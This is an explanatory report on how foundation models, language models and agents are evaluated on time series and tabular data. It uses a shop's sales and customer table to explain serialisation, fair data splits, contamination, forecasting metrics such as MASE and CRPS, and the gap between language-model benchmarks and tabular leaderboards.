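# Time Series and Tables in the Evaluation of Foundation Models and Agents

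## Time series, tables and the kinds of model tested on them

A time series is a record of one or more quantities in time order, such as a city's hourly electricity demand or a patient's heart rate. Tabular data are records in rows, with columns of different types, such as numbers, categories, dates and short text. Banks, hospitals, factories and shops hold much of their information in these two forms, and people have long used statistical methods to make predictions from it. In the last few years they have also begun to use foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data so that others can apply them to many tasks. The most familiar are language models, which learn mainly from text, but others learn from time series or tables. A language model can also work on a data file as an agent, by writing and running code. Evaluating any of these means testing how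 well it does on data outside its training and whether it beats the methods it would replace.

*From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data* (Zhang, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) lists credit scoring, fraud detection, clinical decisions and demand planning among the uses of predictions from time series and tables. In one case it describes, Amazon replaced hand-set rules with forecasts of demand for its Athena query service and cut the pool of reserve machines by 30–45% for some machine types.

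### A shop's sales and its customers

Imagine a shop that counts the items it sells each day. Two weeks of its sales make a short time series of fourteen numbers, laid out here by week for the eye:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 26 | 35 | 51 | 18 |
| Week 2 | 24 | 23 | 30 | 27 | 38 | 55 | 17 |

The shop also delivers to subscribers and keeps a table of them, with a last column for who left:

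| Customer | Joined | Plan | Orders last quarter | Complaints | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | March 2024 | basic | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 102 | November 2023 | premium | 9 | 0 | no |
| 103 | January 2025 | basic | 7 | 0 | no |
| 104 | August 2024 | basic | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 105 | May 2025 | premium | 3 | 1 | no |
| 106 | June 2025 | basic | 2 | 0 | ? |

*A Survey on Foundation Models for Structured Data* (2026) identifies order as the basic difference between tables and time series. Shuffling the rows of a customer table loses no information, but shuffling the days in a time series removes patterns such as a Saturday peak. The survey adds a difficulty that the two share: neither comes in natural units the way text comes in words. A word means roughly the same thing in many documents, while a 2 means something different under "Orders last quarter" than under "Complaints".

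### Prediction, computed answers and whole analyses

Some questions require prediction because the data do not contain the answers. Examples are how many items the shop will sell next Saturday and whether customer 106 will leave.

Other questions have answers that anyone can work out by hand. For example, the shop's best day was the second Saturday, with 55 items, and two customers on the basic plan have left. A test of such questions measures whether a system can find the right cells and do the right arithmetic on them.

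Other requests are closer to what the owner would actually ask, such as whether to hire a second assistant for Saturdays or which customers to ring before they leave. Answering them involves checking the records for gaps, deciding what counts as having left, choosing a method, testing it on past data, and giving a recommendation with some indication of how certain it is. Prediction and computed answers are both steps in this work. *TimeSage-MT* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about time series, observes that earlier benchmarks pose one question per task, whereas an analyst runs a chain of dependent analyses and revises them when the client changes direction.

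Benchmarks often combine these tasks. *TS-Agent* (2025) describes a "reasoning" benchmark by Merrill and colleagues with three families of task: choosing the most plausible story of how a series arose, answering factual questions about one or two series, and forecasting with the help of some text. An average score across all three would be a poor measure of whether a model can forecast. Even in a test of forecasting alone, the cause of a failure can be unclear. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model may forecast badly because it misread the history or because it could not extend the pattern, and proposes pairing each forecast with a task in which the model only has to reproduce its input.

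### The systems under test

The oldest models tested are the baselines, simple or established methods that a new model must beat. For the shop, a seasonal naive forecast copies last week's sales, so it predicts 55 for Saturday. Exponential smoothing averages past values with more weight on recent ones, and ARIMA fits an equation that links each day's sales to earlier days and earlier errors. Both estimate their settings from the shop's own series. For the customer table, the standard method is gradient-boosted trees, a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It trains on customers with known outcomes, ideally thousands of them, and then classifies customer 106. According to *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026), such trees were the strongest predictors on tables for two decades.

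A time-series foundation model is already trained on a large collection of other series. The user supplies the fourteen numbers and gets a forecast, usually with a range around it. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes two ways to encode the numbers. Chronos, a model from Amazon, rescales the values, assigns each to one of a fixed set of bins, and continues the sequence of bins much as a language model continues a sentence. It can't distinguish between values in the same bin, which limits its precision. TimesFM and Moirai instead divide the series into patches of consecutive days and keep the real values. By October 2026, the current versions included TimesFM 3.0, Chronos-2 and Toto 2.0, which *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compares with several naive forecasts.

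Some of these models also accept covariates, side series such as a shop's calendar of planned promotions. *t0* (2026) tests one model with and without covariates on a public benchmark. Covariates with known future values raised the model's skill, a measure of improvement over a baseline, by 6.3 points, while those known only for the past raised it by 2.7.

A tabular foundation model takes the rows for customers 101 to 105, with their outcomes, and the row for customer 106, without one, and returns a probability that customer 106 will leave. In the design that Qu and colleagues describe, an encoder compares cells within columns and within rows and compresses each row into a list of numbers. A second network then compares the compressed row for customer 106 with the labelled rows. The training data are entirely artificial. A generator draws a random graph of causes and effects, passes random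 values through it, uses some points in the graph as columns and one as the target, and adds noise and missing values. It discards tables on which a small group of decision trees cannot reliably predict the target better than simply guessing the average. After training on enough of these tables, the network can make predictions on real ones.

The first model of this type, TabPFN, could take about 1,000 rows and 100 columns; the version in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) takes a million rows and 6,000 columns. A tabular model can also forecast the shop's sales if it is given one row per day, with columns for details such as the weekday. TabPFN-3.5 did better on a forecasting benchmark than an earlier version that Prior Labs had built specially for time series.

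A language model alone gets the question and the series or table as text in a prompt, and writes its answer as text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. For the Saturday question, it might load the sales file, run code to average past Saturdays, call ARIMA or Chronos, and check the result against the second week before replying, without ever copying the numbers out as text. In *LLM Agents for Time-Series*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if the language model makes at least one choice that alters a workflow of several steps, so a single prompt does not qualify. Xu and colleagues prefer a sliding scale, with the single prompt as its lowest point.

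An agent's score reflects the combination of model, tools and instructions. Chen, Qin and colleagues note that the agents now competitive on forecasting leaderboards became so by using strong time-series models, not by replacing them. They also warn that early mistakes affect later steps. If an agent misreads the date column, everything after that step is wrong, however good the forecasting model is.

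### Turning numbers into text

Serialisation means converting a table or series into text that a language model can read. According to *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025), most benchmarks that give tables to language models depend on it, using formats such as HTML, Markdown and JSON.

One well-known way to write a series as text puts a space between digits and a comma between time steps. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) gives an example that matches the shop's first three days, in which 22, 25, 28 becomes "2 2, 2 5, 2 8". Language models split text into tokens, and they may split neighbouring numbers in different places. The spaces force one token per digit but make the prompt longer. For a table, a common choice is to write each row as column names and values, as *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot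 Tabular Classification* (2026) does. The row for customer 106 would become "Plan: basic, Orders last quarter: 2, Complaints: 0".

The format in which a table is written out can greatly affect how well a language model reads it. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) tested three small language models on looking up one cell in the same 256-cell tables, written out either row by row or column by column with each heading beside its values. The models did better with the row-by-row text on tall tables (64 rows, 4 columns), by 42 to 54 percentage points, and with the column-by-column text on wide ones (4 rows, 64 columns), by 35 to 59 points.

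The errors show why. When one of the models read a wide table row by row, its answer came from the correct row 69% of the time but from the correct column only 4% of the time, because it could only identify a value's column by counting along the line. The tables were synthetic and the models small, so the swing may be a different size in the largest current models. Ma and colleagues recommend database queries or code for exact lookup in any case.

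Prediction seems less sensitive to text format than lookup. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) compares five text formats on 32 row-classification datasets. The best format beat the worst by only 1.0 to 1.5 places in the average ranking, a smaller effect than adding more example rows. This is plausible because a prediction can draw on many cells, while a lookup fails if the model misses the one it needs.

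### Learning from the input

A tabular foundation model predicts the outcome for customer 106 from examples supplied as input, here customers 101 to 105 and their outcomes, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. A language model does the same if its prompt contains the five customers' serialised records and outcomes. Gradient-boosted trees do not, because they have to train on the table first.

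Zero-shot forecasting means forecasting a series from its own history with a model not trained on that dataset. The name is slightly misleading because the model does get data, namely the shop's fourteen days. Chen and Wang use "zero-shot" for the situation and "in-context learning" for the mechanism by which the model forecasts in that situation.

### Fair and unfair tests

To test a predictor on a table, researchers hide the outcomes in some rows and let the predictor train on the other rows or use them as examples. They choose which rows to use for testing based on what they assume about the data. A random selection is enough if the data are IID (independent and identically distributed), meaning that the training and test rows are independent draws from the same distribution.

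*Beyond IID* (2026) uses two people who work on the same card payments to show when a random split is fair. Alice investigates past fraud, so her test cases come from the same pool as her training cases and a random split is fair. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he must train on earlier payments and test on later ones. With a random split, the model could learn from payments made after the ones it is tested on, and he would overestimate its performance. The shop is in Bob's position if it wants to predict which customers will leave next quarter. If it wants predictions for a new branch, it needs a grouped split, which puts all of a branch's customers in either the training set or the test set.

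Contamination is the presence of test data, or data closely tied to them, in a model's training material. If the shop had once published its sales for a forecasting competition, a foundation model might have trained on the same Saturday it is now asked to predict. Training on a neighbouring branch's sales for the same dates could compromise the test nearly as much, since the same holidays affect both. Chen and Wang point out that outsiders struggle to check for contamination because developers do not always fully disclose their training data, and that the problem had no close equivalent in the older practice of fitting one model per dataset. Pretraining only on artificial tables keeps test rows out of the weights, although developers can still tune a design to suit familiar benchmarks. *Foundation Models for Structured Data*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, lists contamination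 among the problems shared by research on series and research on tables.

Target leakage is information in the input columns that would not be available when the prediction is made. Suppose the customer table had a column for "final refund sent". Only customers who have left receive one, so a model would score almost perfectly on past customers and be no help with customer 106. In the sales series, the equivalent would be using Saturday's measured rainfall to forecast Saturday's sales. A careful reader can catch target leakage by checking when each column's values became known, but this check doesn't reveal contamination, which is in the model's weights.

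### No answer key and no human score

Most tests of language models have an answer key, as do questions whose answers can be computed from data. Predictions don't have one in the same sense, because the outcome alone doesn't show how good a prediction was. If a model forecasts on Friday that a shop will sell 57 items on Saturday and the shop sells 52, the forecast was off by five but may still have been the best anyone could make. A forecast of exactly 52 may have been luck. Benchmarks therefore measure how close a model comes over many forecasts, with scores such as MASE, which divides the average error by that of a naive forecast.

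Zero error is not a sensible target either, because even the best possible prediction can be far from it. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) demonstrates this with people's attempts to make up random coin flips. The lowest achievable error in predicting the next flip from the earlier ones was about 0.244, against 0.25 for a naive guess. The most that any theory could improve on guessing was therefore about 0.006, and existing theories of behaviour had captured some 13–15% of that. The lowest error could be calculated because short strings of flips recur often enough to tabulate what follows each one. The shop's history has happened only once, so nobody knows the lowest error that a forecaster of its sales could reach.

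A bad forecast can also get a good score. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows a forecast by TimesFM 2.5 that missed all the spikes in the series but had a favourable MASE of 0.662. For the shop, a similar forecast would be right on weekdays but wrong on Saturdays, so it wouldn't help the owner decide about Saturday staff.

Forecasting benchmarks also seldom have a human score. The makers of a text benchmark can pay experts to take the test and report how close a model comes to them, but it is hard to imagine people working through thousands of series by eye. There are exceptions. Xu and colleagues describe questions about events, such as whether a law will pass by a given date, where forecasting crowds and expert forecasters provide a standard. *Forecasting Company Fundamentals* (2024) scored analysts and models on forecasts of revenue a year ahead for the same companies.

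Other benchmarks compare models with a simple baseline instead of with people. In Chen and Wang's July 2026 snapshot of the GIFT-Eval leaderboard, where lower is better, the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats last season's values, scores 1 by definition, an automatically fitted ARIMA scores 0.912 and Chronos-2 scores 0.485. Chronos-2's loss is therefore roughly half that of the seasonal naive forecast, though whether that is accurate enough to plan Saturday's staffing depends on the shop. Tabular benchmarks often rank models against one another, for example by Elo, a rating computed from pairwise wins and losses.

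## What language-model benchmarks include and leave out

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines a language model's results on several tests into one number for ranking general-purpose models. The choice of tests is a fair guide to what people who compare these models think is worth measuring. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding and science each get a quarter of the weight, and factual and exam questions get the remaining quarter.

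### The nine evaluations of the Intelligence Index

An evaluation can include tables in its materials, require calculations on them, or require predictions of values they do not contain. The count below treats time series as tables and is based on Artificial Analysis's published descriptions of the evaluations, not on the individual tasks. Each of these uses is marked "stated" if it appears in the description, "possible" if the work described could easily include it, and "no sign" otherwise.

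| Evaluation | Weight | What the model does | Tables as material | Calculation over tables | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Produces files for long business projects | stated | possible | possible |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carries out office workflows in simulated apps | stated | possible | no sign |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answers questions about long professional documents | possible | possible | no sign |
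| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes the code of open-source projects | no sign | no sign | no sign |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Does technical jobs by typing commands | possible | possible | possible |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Does research jobs by typing commands | possible | possible | possible |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solves science problems whose answers are formulas, numbers or short programs | no sign | no sign | no sign |
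| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Answers factual questions or declines to | no sign | no sign | no sign |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answers very hard exam questions | no sign | no sign | no sign |

Only AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA, which together make up 20% of the weight, are described as using tables. AA-Briefcase gives an agent thousands of files from a simulated workplace, including spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts. In AutomationBench-AA, the agent does office tasks across simulated versions of Google Sheets, Salesforce, Gmail and other apps. GDP.pdf and the two Terminal-Bench suites, which make up another 30%, probably contain some tables too, since professional documents and scientific work often include them.

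No description explicitly requires a model to calculate anything from a table, so none counts under the strict rule. But an agent that is given spreadsheets and a Python sandbox, and graded on the quality of its analysis, almost certainly has to do some calculation, such as adding up a column.

Prediction is a clearer case, because none of the nine descriptions mentions forecasting, time series or filling in a column. The most likely exception is Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks include data processing and model training. One of them might well require a trained model to reach a certain accuracy on new rows. Even so, it would be one of 66 tasks in a suite that makes up 10% of the Index, or about 0.15% of the final score, and it would be scored only as pass or fail.

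AA-Briefcase could easily include a sales forecast, since business projects often do, but its scoring would reveal little about the forecast's accuracy. Language models judge the submissions. For pass-or-fail criteria, a judge sees the task, the criterion and the submitted files, but not the source data. In other checks, a judge picks which of two submissions has the deeper analysis or looks more professional. A criterion could require a particular figure, but no step compares forecasts with later sales, so a well-presented forecast could score higher than a more accurate one.

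Artificial Analysis also runs fourteen evaluations outside the Index and lists none of them as a test of forecasting or tabular prediction. In one of them, AA-AnalystAgent, agents answer questions by running Python code.

### Launch tables

A company chooses which benchmarks to include when it announces a model, so the choice reflects what it expects buyers to care about. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, along with Mythos 5.2, a version for vetted users. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, counts fourteen benchmarks in the launch table. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counts fifteen lines of scores, because AA-Briefcase has two. Vonk and Franzen together name eight of the fourteen benchmarks.

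Under the same rule, only AutomationBench and AA-Briefcase, of the eight, have tables in their stated materials. The Remote Labor Index consists of real jobs of the kind freelancers do, which could include some data work. The other five cover coding (FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2), cybersecurity (CyScenarioBench), protein design and simulated robotics. None of the eight tests prediction from tables or time series.

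The big gains over the previous version came in long, unsupervised work. Vonk reports a rise from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index and from 27.6% to 64.9% in simulated robotics. Another model came first on only two benchmarks, which are also the only two with spreadsheets. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench against Fable's 51.4%, and Anthropic's own cheaper model, Opus 5.5, won the head-to-head ranking on AA-Briefcase by 1,800 to 1,785. These results don't establish a weakness with tables, because the margins are small and both benchmarks also test many other skills.

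The text around the table has a similar emphasis. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with software migrations, three electronic devices designed from scratch, solutions to two problems in black-hole physics and a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an announcement from the same autumn, presents benchmarks of mathematics, unfamiliar puzzles, scientific and technical work, and computer use. None focuses on forecasting or tabular prediction, but OpenAI shows the model using Excel and Power BI, a Microsoft program for business charts, and says it can analyse scientific data and plot the results.

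A count of benchmarks cannot show whether a missing test hides a weakness. If the models that do best at coding and office work also forecast best, a forecasting test would only repeat the existing ranking. But if they forecast badly, a hospital that used Index scores to pick a model for forecasting would end up with a poor one. Telling these cases apart requires scores for the same models on both kinds of test, and the leaderboards for tabular prediction are the obvious place to look.

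### Tabular leaderboards without language models

In *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?*, Çelik and Purucker report that language models are, in turn, consistently absent from standard comparisons of tabular prediction methods. They list 36 benchmarks and dataset collections for tabular prediction, plus two newer leaderboards, TabArena and its extension BeyondArena, which has around 140 datasets.

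Çelik works in developer relations at Prior Labs, and Purucker is a benchmarking researcher there. The company sells TabPFN, so it benefits if customers conclude that language models are the wrong tool for predicting from tables. That is a reason to test each of their explanations separately, though they also concede points that don't help the company.

One explanation is serialisation. Çelik and Purucker warn that the choice between CSV, JSON and Markdown can unfairly change the results. Ma and colleagues found that this is a serious problem for looking up single cells, but it seems to be a smaller one for prediction.

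A benchmark could also use one format for every model. When Artificial Analysis runs GDP.pdf, it gives every model the same extracted text, plus page images for models that accept them. It warns that its scores are not comparable with those of Surge AI, the benchmark's maker, which supplies the documents differently and uses another judge. An agent that opens the data file with code avoids the format problem altogether.

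Cost is harder to dismiss, although Çelik and Purucker give no figures for it. A rough estimate is possible from the prices that Franzen lists for Fable 5.2: $40 per million tokens of output, and $0.20 per million tokens of input that the service has already stored from an earlier request. Suppose that each table supplies 1,000 labelled rows of 100 tokens each, and that the model then predicts 500 further rows one at a time, with 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each. One prediction costs about six cents:

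- re-reading the 100,000 stored tokens of labelled rows: 2 cents
- writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning: 4 cents
- reading the new row: less than a tenth of a cent

One pass over 50 such tables costs about $1,600, or about $10,600 with ten times as much reasoning, which isn't much by the field's standards. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, Fable wrote 275 million tokens in its run on the Intelligence Index, which cost $11,000 at list price, excluding input. But Çelik and Purucker have in mind hundreds of datasets with thousands of rows. With 300 tables and 5,000 test rows in each, the cost exceeds $90,000 even with short reasoning, and repeating the test on several random splits would multiply that.

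The most thorough design is therefore too expensive, at least for a university group, but a modest one is affordable. Table size is a firmer limit than cost. Fable's one-million-token input window would hold about 10,000 of these rows, while the latest TabPFN accepts a million rows.

Çelik and Purucker treat contamination as the core obstacle. Many public tables have been on the web for years in machine-readable form, so a large language model may have memorised the answers. Keeping the test data secret would remedy this, but it would slow down tabular researchers, who rely on open datasets to develop their methods.

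This is a good reason not to add language models to the existing leaderboards, but a weaker reason for having no separate leaderboard, because secret test data are routine elsewhere in language-model testing. Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench-AA on 657 private tasks, and when it revised AA-Omniscience it removed the 600 questions it had made public. For AA-Briefcase, it also offers a small public sample for developers. The same arrangement should work for tables, if somebody can find enough good ones that have never been online.

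Çelik and Purucker also argue that the result would not justify the expense, since all the evidence so far suggests that language models are not good enough at ordinary tabular prediction. They cite four papers for this view but acknowledge that no exhaustive benchmark results exist to support it. The expectation that the models will fail keeps people from running a large benchmark, and it persists partly because nobody has run one. The smaller experiments are substantial evidence, but they don't show how a late-2026 model would rank across a hundred datasets.

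A known exception to this expectation is that language models do well on tables with 64 or fewer labelled rows, where understanding what the columns mean helps more than statistics do. The shop with five labelled customers is an example. Çelik and Purucker question whether predicting from so few rows is a real task or an artefact of how researchers construct benchmarks. New businesses and rare diseases have few labelled cases, which suggests that the task is real, though it may be uncommon.

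They also point to requirements that practitioners rarely write down. A model has to answer fast enough, fit into standard software, and often run without sending data outside the organization. According to Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 at its highest setting takes nearly four minutes to begin an answer, which is too slow to stop a fraudulent card payment as it happens. That is a reason not to use the model for that job, but a leaderboard can show this limitation by listing time and cost beside accuracy, as the Index already does.

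Low demand seems to explain the shortage of time-series and table benchmarks better than the last proposed reason, which is that the work is miserable. Model versions change in the middle of an experiment, and whenever a model does badly, someone replies that the testers used it wrongly. Both problems apply equally to tests of coding or exam questions, but people put up with them when enough readers want the results. Artificial Analysis maintains more than twenty such tests and retries failed calls up to thirty times.

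Çelik and Purucker think language models will very likely appear on future tabular leaderboards. Makers of tabular models are moving to closed online services, so the field will need hidden test data in any case to prevent cheating. Once that data exists, somebody will pay to enter a language model.

### From a 2024 complaint to SAP's purchase

Before TabArena, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2024) had already argued in *Position* that machine learning overlooks tables. They urged researchers to build large foundation models for tables, which they said received "hardly any research attention" despite their importance in medicine, finance and science. They noted that the report which introduced the term "foundation model" did not cover tabular ones in its more than 200 pages.

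Their main evidence about researchers' attention was a chart of papers accepted at recent machine-learning conferences, sorted by keywords in the abstracts. The number of papers on language models was growing rapidly, while there were few on tabular foundation models. They called the count a rough estimate, and a keyword search does miss papers that use tables without mentioning them in the abstract, but the gap was wide enough that a better search would probably not have closed it. The chart covers research topics, however, and doesn't show what benchmarks contain.

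Van Breugel and van der Schaar guessed at several causes. Researchers had long lacked large collections of tables, although one with 627 million had recently appeared. Established methods were also so strong that new ones often failed to beat them, which made the new methods hard to publish. And people can judge a poem or a picture at a glance but get little from looking at a table. They also suspected that many of their readers found tables "dry".

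The difficulty of judging forecasts at a glance also helps explain what the Intelligence Index includes and leaves out. AA-Briefcase relies on judges who can tell which of two business reports is better by reading them. Judges can't tell which of two sales forecasts will be more accurate that way, so a forecasting test needs real outcomes that the model has never seen, which are harder to obtain than a judge's opinion.

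Much of what the position paper asked for now exists. Tabular foundation models were once a curiosity and are now products. The shortage of real tables turned out to matter less than it seemed, since models such as the one Qu and colleagues describe train entirely on artificial ones. Stan (2026), in *SAP's EUR 1bn bet on AI is about tables, not chatbots*, reported in July that SAP, the German business-software company, had completed its purchase of Prior Labs and was investing more than €1 billion in it over four years. However, the investment went to specialised tabular models and did nothing directly to get language models tested on the same data.

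### Whether "neglected" is the right word

Agent tests arguably do not neglect tables and time series. Half the weight of the Intelligence Index is on evaluations that include, or may well include, tables, and no evaluation has more weight than AA-Briefcase, which includes spreadsheets. OpenAI demonstrates its flagship model in Excel. GDPval-AA, a test of tasks from 44 occupations that belonged to the Index until version 5.0, gives agents a sandbox with the standard programs for gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and statsmodels, a package that can fit ARIMA models.

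On this view, a good agent would recognise that a job calls for a forecast, choose a method, run it and check the result, so it does not matter whether a language model can extend a column of numbers from the prompt alone. Tests of office work and coding already cover most of those steps. Specialised forecasting methods work well and take little compute, so there is little reason for a general model to compete with them or for a general index to give space to a skill that software can supply. Artificial Analysis also leaves visual reasoning, speech and multilingual performance out of the Index and reports them separately, although they are widely considered important.

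This objection holds for spreadsheets and for data analysis in general, but it is less convincing for prediction. An agent with XGBoost in its sandbox may still split the data wrongly or train on a column that reveals the answer, and a judge who reads only the finished report may never notice. Catching such errors requires scoring the agent's predictions against outcomes it could not see, and no description of the nine evaluations mentions such a score.

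Narrowness alone also doesn't keep a test out of the Index. A tenth of its weight comes from 40 science problems, which Artificial Analysis chose by discarding the 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. Credit scoring, fraud detection and demand planning are hardly more obscure than those problems.

"Neglected" is therefore too strong a word for tabular data in language-model testing, and it has not fit tabular models since the SAP purchase. It does describe prediction by language models and agents, which spans two fields with separate leaderboards. A bank that wants to compare Fable 5.2 with TabPFN for credit scoring can find many scores for each, but hardly any from the same test.

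## How forecasting benchmarks score models on archived series

A forecasting archive is a collection of series whose later values are known. Benchmark makers hide the end of each series, have models forecast it, and compare the forecasts with the actual values. The best-known leaderboards for time-series foundation models all work this way, because anyone can repeat the test without waiting for new data.

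### Scoring one forecast

Benchmark makers reserve the last part of the data for testing and fix a horizon, the number of future steps to forecast. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) reserves the final 10% of each dataset. The model sees everything up to a cutoff and forecasts one horizon ahead. The cutoff then moves forward by one horizon, and the model receives the true values for the steps it just forecast before forecasting the next ones. With a one-week horizon, a year of daily sales would give five forecasts in its last 36 days.

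A single window could fall on a holiday or a strike, so using more windows makes the score more reliable, but it also takes more computing. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses up to 20 windows for a dataset with fewer than ten series and only one for a dataset with more than 2,000, because averaging over that many series already reduces the effect of chance.

The usual score for a single-number forecast is MASE, the mean absolute scaled error. Suppose a series runs 10, 12, 14, 13, 15. A model forecasts 15 and 16 for the next two steps, and the outcomes are 16 and 18. Its errors are 1 and 2, an average of 1.5. Always repeating the latest value would have given errors of 2, 2, 1 and 2 over the history, an average of 1.75. MASE is 1.5 divided by 1.75, or 0.86. For a seasonal series, the divisor is based on the difference between each value and the one a season earlier, such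 as this Saturday's sales and last Saturday's.

This scaling makes errors comparable across data from shops, power stations and hospitals, whatever their units. It becomes unreliable when the history hardly changes, because the divisor is then close to zero.

MASE is scaled by the naive forecast's error on the history, so a value below 1 doesn't prove that the model beat the naive forecast on the test. In the example, repeating 15 for both steps would have given errors of 1 and 3 and a MASE of 1.14. Leaderboards therefore usually divide the model's MASE by the naive forecast's MASE on the same task. Here that gives 0.86 / 1.14 = 0.75, so the model's error was a quarter lower than the naive forecast's. A leaderboard figure such as 0.67 is normally this kind of ratio.

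### Scoring a range of outcomes

A shop that wants to run out of stock on only one Saturday in ten needs to know the 0.9 quantile of demand, the level that demand should stay below nine times out of ten. Most current models forecast several quantiles for each time step.

The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, scores each quantile forecast. If the outcome is above the forecast for quantile q, the loss is 2q times the gap. If the outcome is below it, the loss is 2(1 − q) times the gap. For example, if the model gives 60 as the 0.9 quantile for Saturday, the loss is 2 × 0.1 × 8 = 1.6 if the shop sells 52 and 2 × 0.9 × 8 = 14.4 if it sells 68. Because the loss is nine times as large for an outcome above the forecast as for one equally far below, the model minimizes its expected loss by choosing a value that one outcome in ten exceeds. At the 0.5 quantile, the median, the loss is the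 absolute error.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average of this loss over all levels between 0 and 1. Benchmarks approximate it with nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, but scale it differently. GIFT-Eval divides a dataset's total loss by the total absolute value of its outcomes, so series with larger values weigh more. fev-bench divides each series' loss by that series' historical error, as in MASE.

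GIFT-Eval scores forecasts at nine quantile levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, so it does not test the extremes. *t0* reports that 10.9% of outcomes fell below one model's forecast of the 0.01 quantile, when only 1% should have, because the released software returned the 0.1 quantile for any lower request. Adding a formula for the tails, without retraining the model, reduced this to 1.6%. The fault could not have affected the model's GIFT-Eval score. A hospital that plans for its worst day in a hundred would have to check extreme quantiles separately.

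Gains over the naive forecast also look larger in CRPS than in MASE. On GIFT-Eval, Chronos-2's CRPS is about half that of the seasonal naive forecast, but its MASE is only 30% lower. This is probably partly because copying last season gives a poor estimate of the range of outcomes, which makes the naive forecast easy to beat on CRPS.

### From many scores to one ranking

A benchmark with a hundred tasks yields a hundred scores per model, and the ranking can depend on how its makers combine them. Shchur and colleagues report two summaries. The win rate is the share of comparisons, over all tasks and all rival models, in which a model has the lower error. The skill score is the average percentage by which a model reduces the seasonal naive forecast's error. Three models in their results come out in opposite orders:

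| Model | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |

TabPFN-TS, a tabular model adapted for forecasting, wins less often than the other two but reduces error more on average. This can happen if a model loses many tasks narrowly and wins others by a lot, because the win rate ignores the size of each win or loss. The win rate is suited to choosing the model most likely to be better on the next task, and the skill score to estimating how much a model will reduce error over many tasks.

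A win rate also depends on which other models take part, so win rates from different dates are not comparable. Shchur and colleagues reported a win rate of 91.4% for Chronos-2. By September 2026, after stronger models had joined, *t0* reported 81.2% for the same model, although its skill score was still 47.3%.

The mean rank, which many papers use, always ranks models in the same order as the win rate. Elo-style ratings also give this order if every model attempts every task.

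The benchmarks average error ratios across tasks using the geometric mean. If a model halves the naive forecast's error on one task and doubles it on another, its ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their geometric mean is 1, whereas their ordinary average is 1.25, which would make the model look worse than the naive forecast.

Shchur and colleagues tested whether the models' leads depended on the choice of tasks by randomly resampling their 100 tasks 1,000 times, with replacement, and recomputing each comparison. Chronos-2 remained ahead, but the next two models, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, were too close to rank.

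### From M4 to GIFT-Eval

Early deep-learning papers on forecasting each used their own small selection of datasets. According to Qiao and colleagues, the M4 competition was a milestone because it gave researchers one large shared test. It compared 61 methods on 100,000 univariate series. In its successor, M5, which used retail sales data, gradient-boosted trees took most of the top places.

Researchers who adapted transformers, the type of network behind language models, to forecasting mostly used a small group of long-horizon datasets. Shchur and colleagues count nine datasets and 36 tasks in this group. The usual settings include a horizon of 720 steps, which is seven and a half days at 15-minute intervals but nearly two years of daily data. Critics also objected that the datasets were too similar. The 2021 Monash archive was broader, with 42 datasets from several fields, and later benchmarks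 took much of their data from it.

Salesforce published GIFT-Eval in October 2024 to test models on datasets they had not trained on. It has 23 datasets with about 144,000 series from seven domains: economics and finance, energy, healthcare, nature, sales, transport, and web and cloud operations. Aksu and colleagues made 97 tasks from these datasets by using some of them at several recording frequencies and forecast horizons. The medium and long horizons are 10 and 15 times as long as the short one. They also supply a pretraining collection that does not overlap with the test data.

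GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks reuse 23 datasets, so they provide less independent evidence than 97 tasks on separate datasets would. Covariates also play little or no role in the benchmark. A model forecasting a shop's sales would receive past sales but no information about next week's promotion.

### Covariates in fev-bench, and Datadog's BOOM

Amazon researchers designed fev-bench, first published in September 2025, partly to fill this gap. Its 100 tasks come from 96 datasets, most of which are used with only one forecast horizon. Forty-six of the tasks include covariates, some of which never change, such as a shop's location. Earlier collections had left out the covariates that came with several well-known retail datasets.

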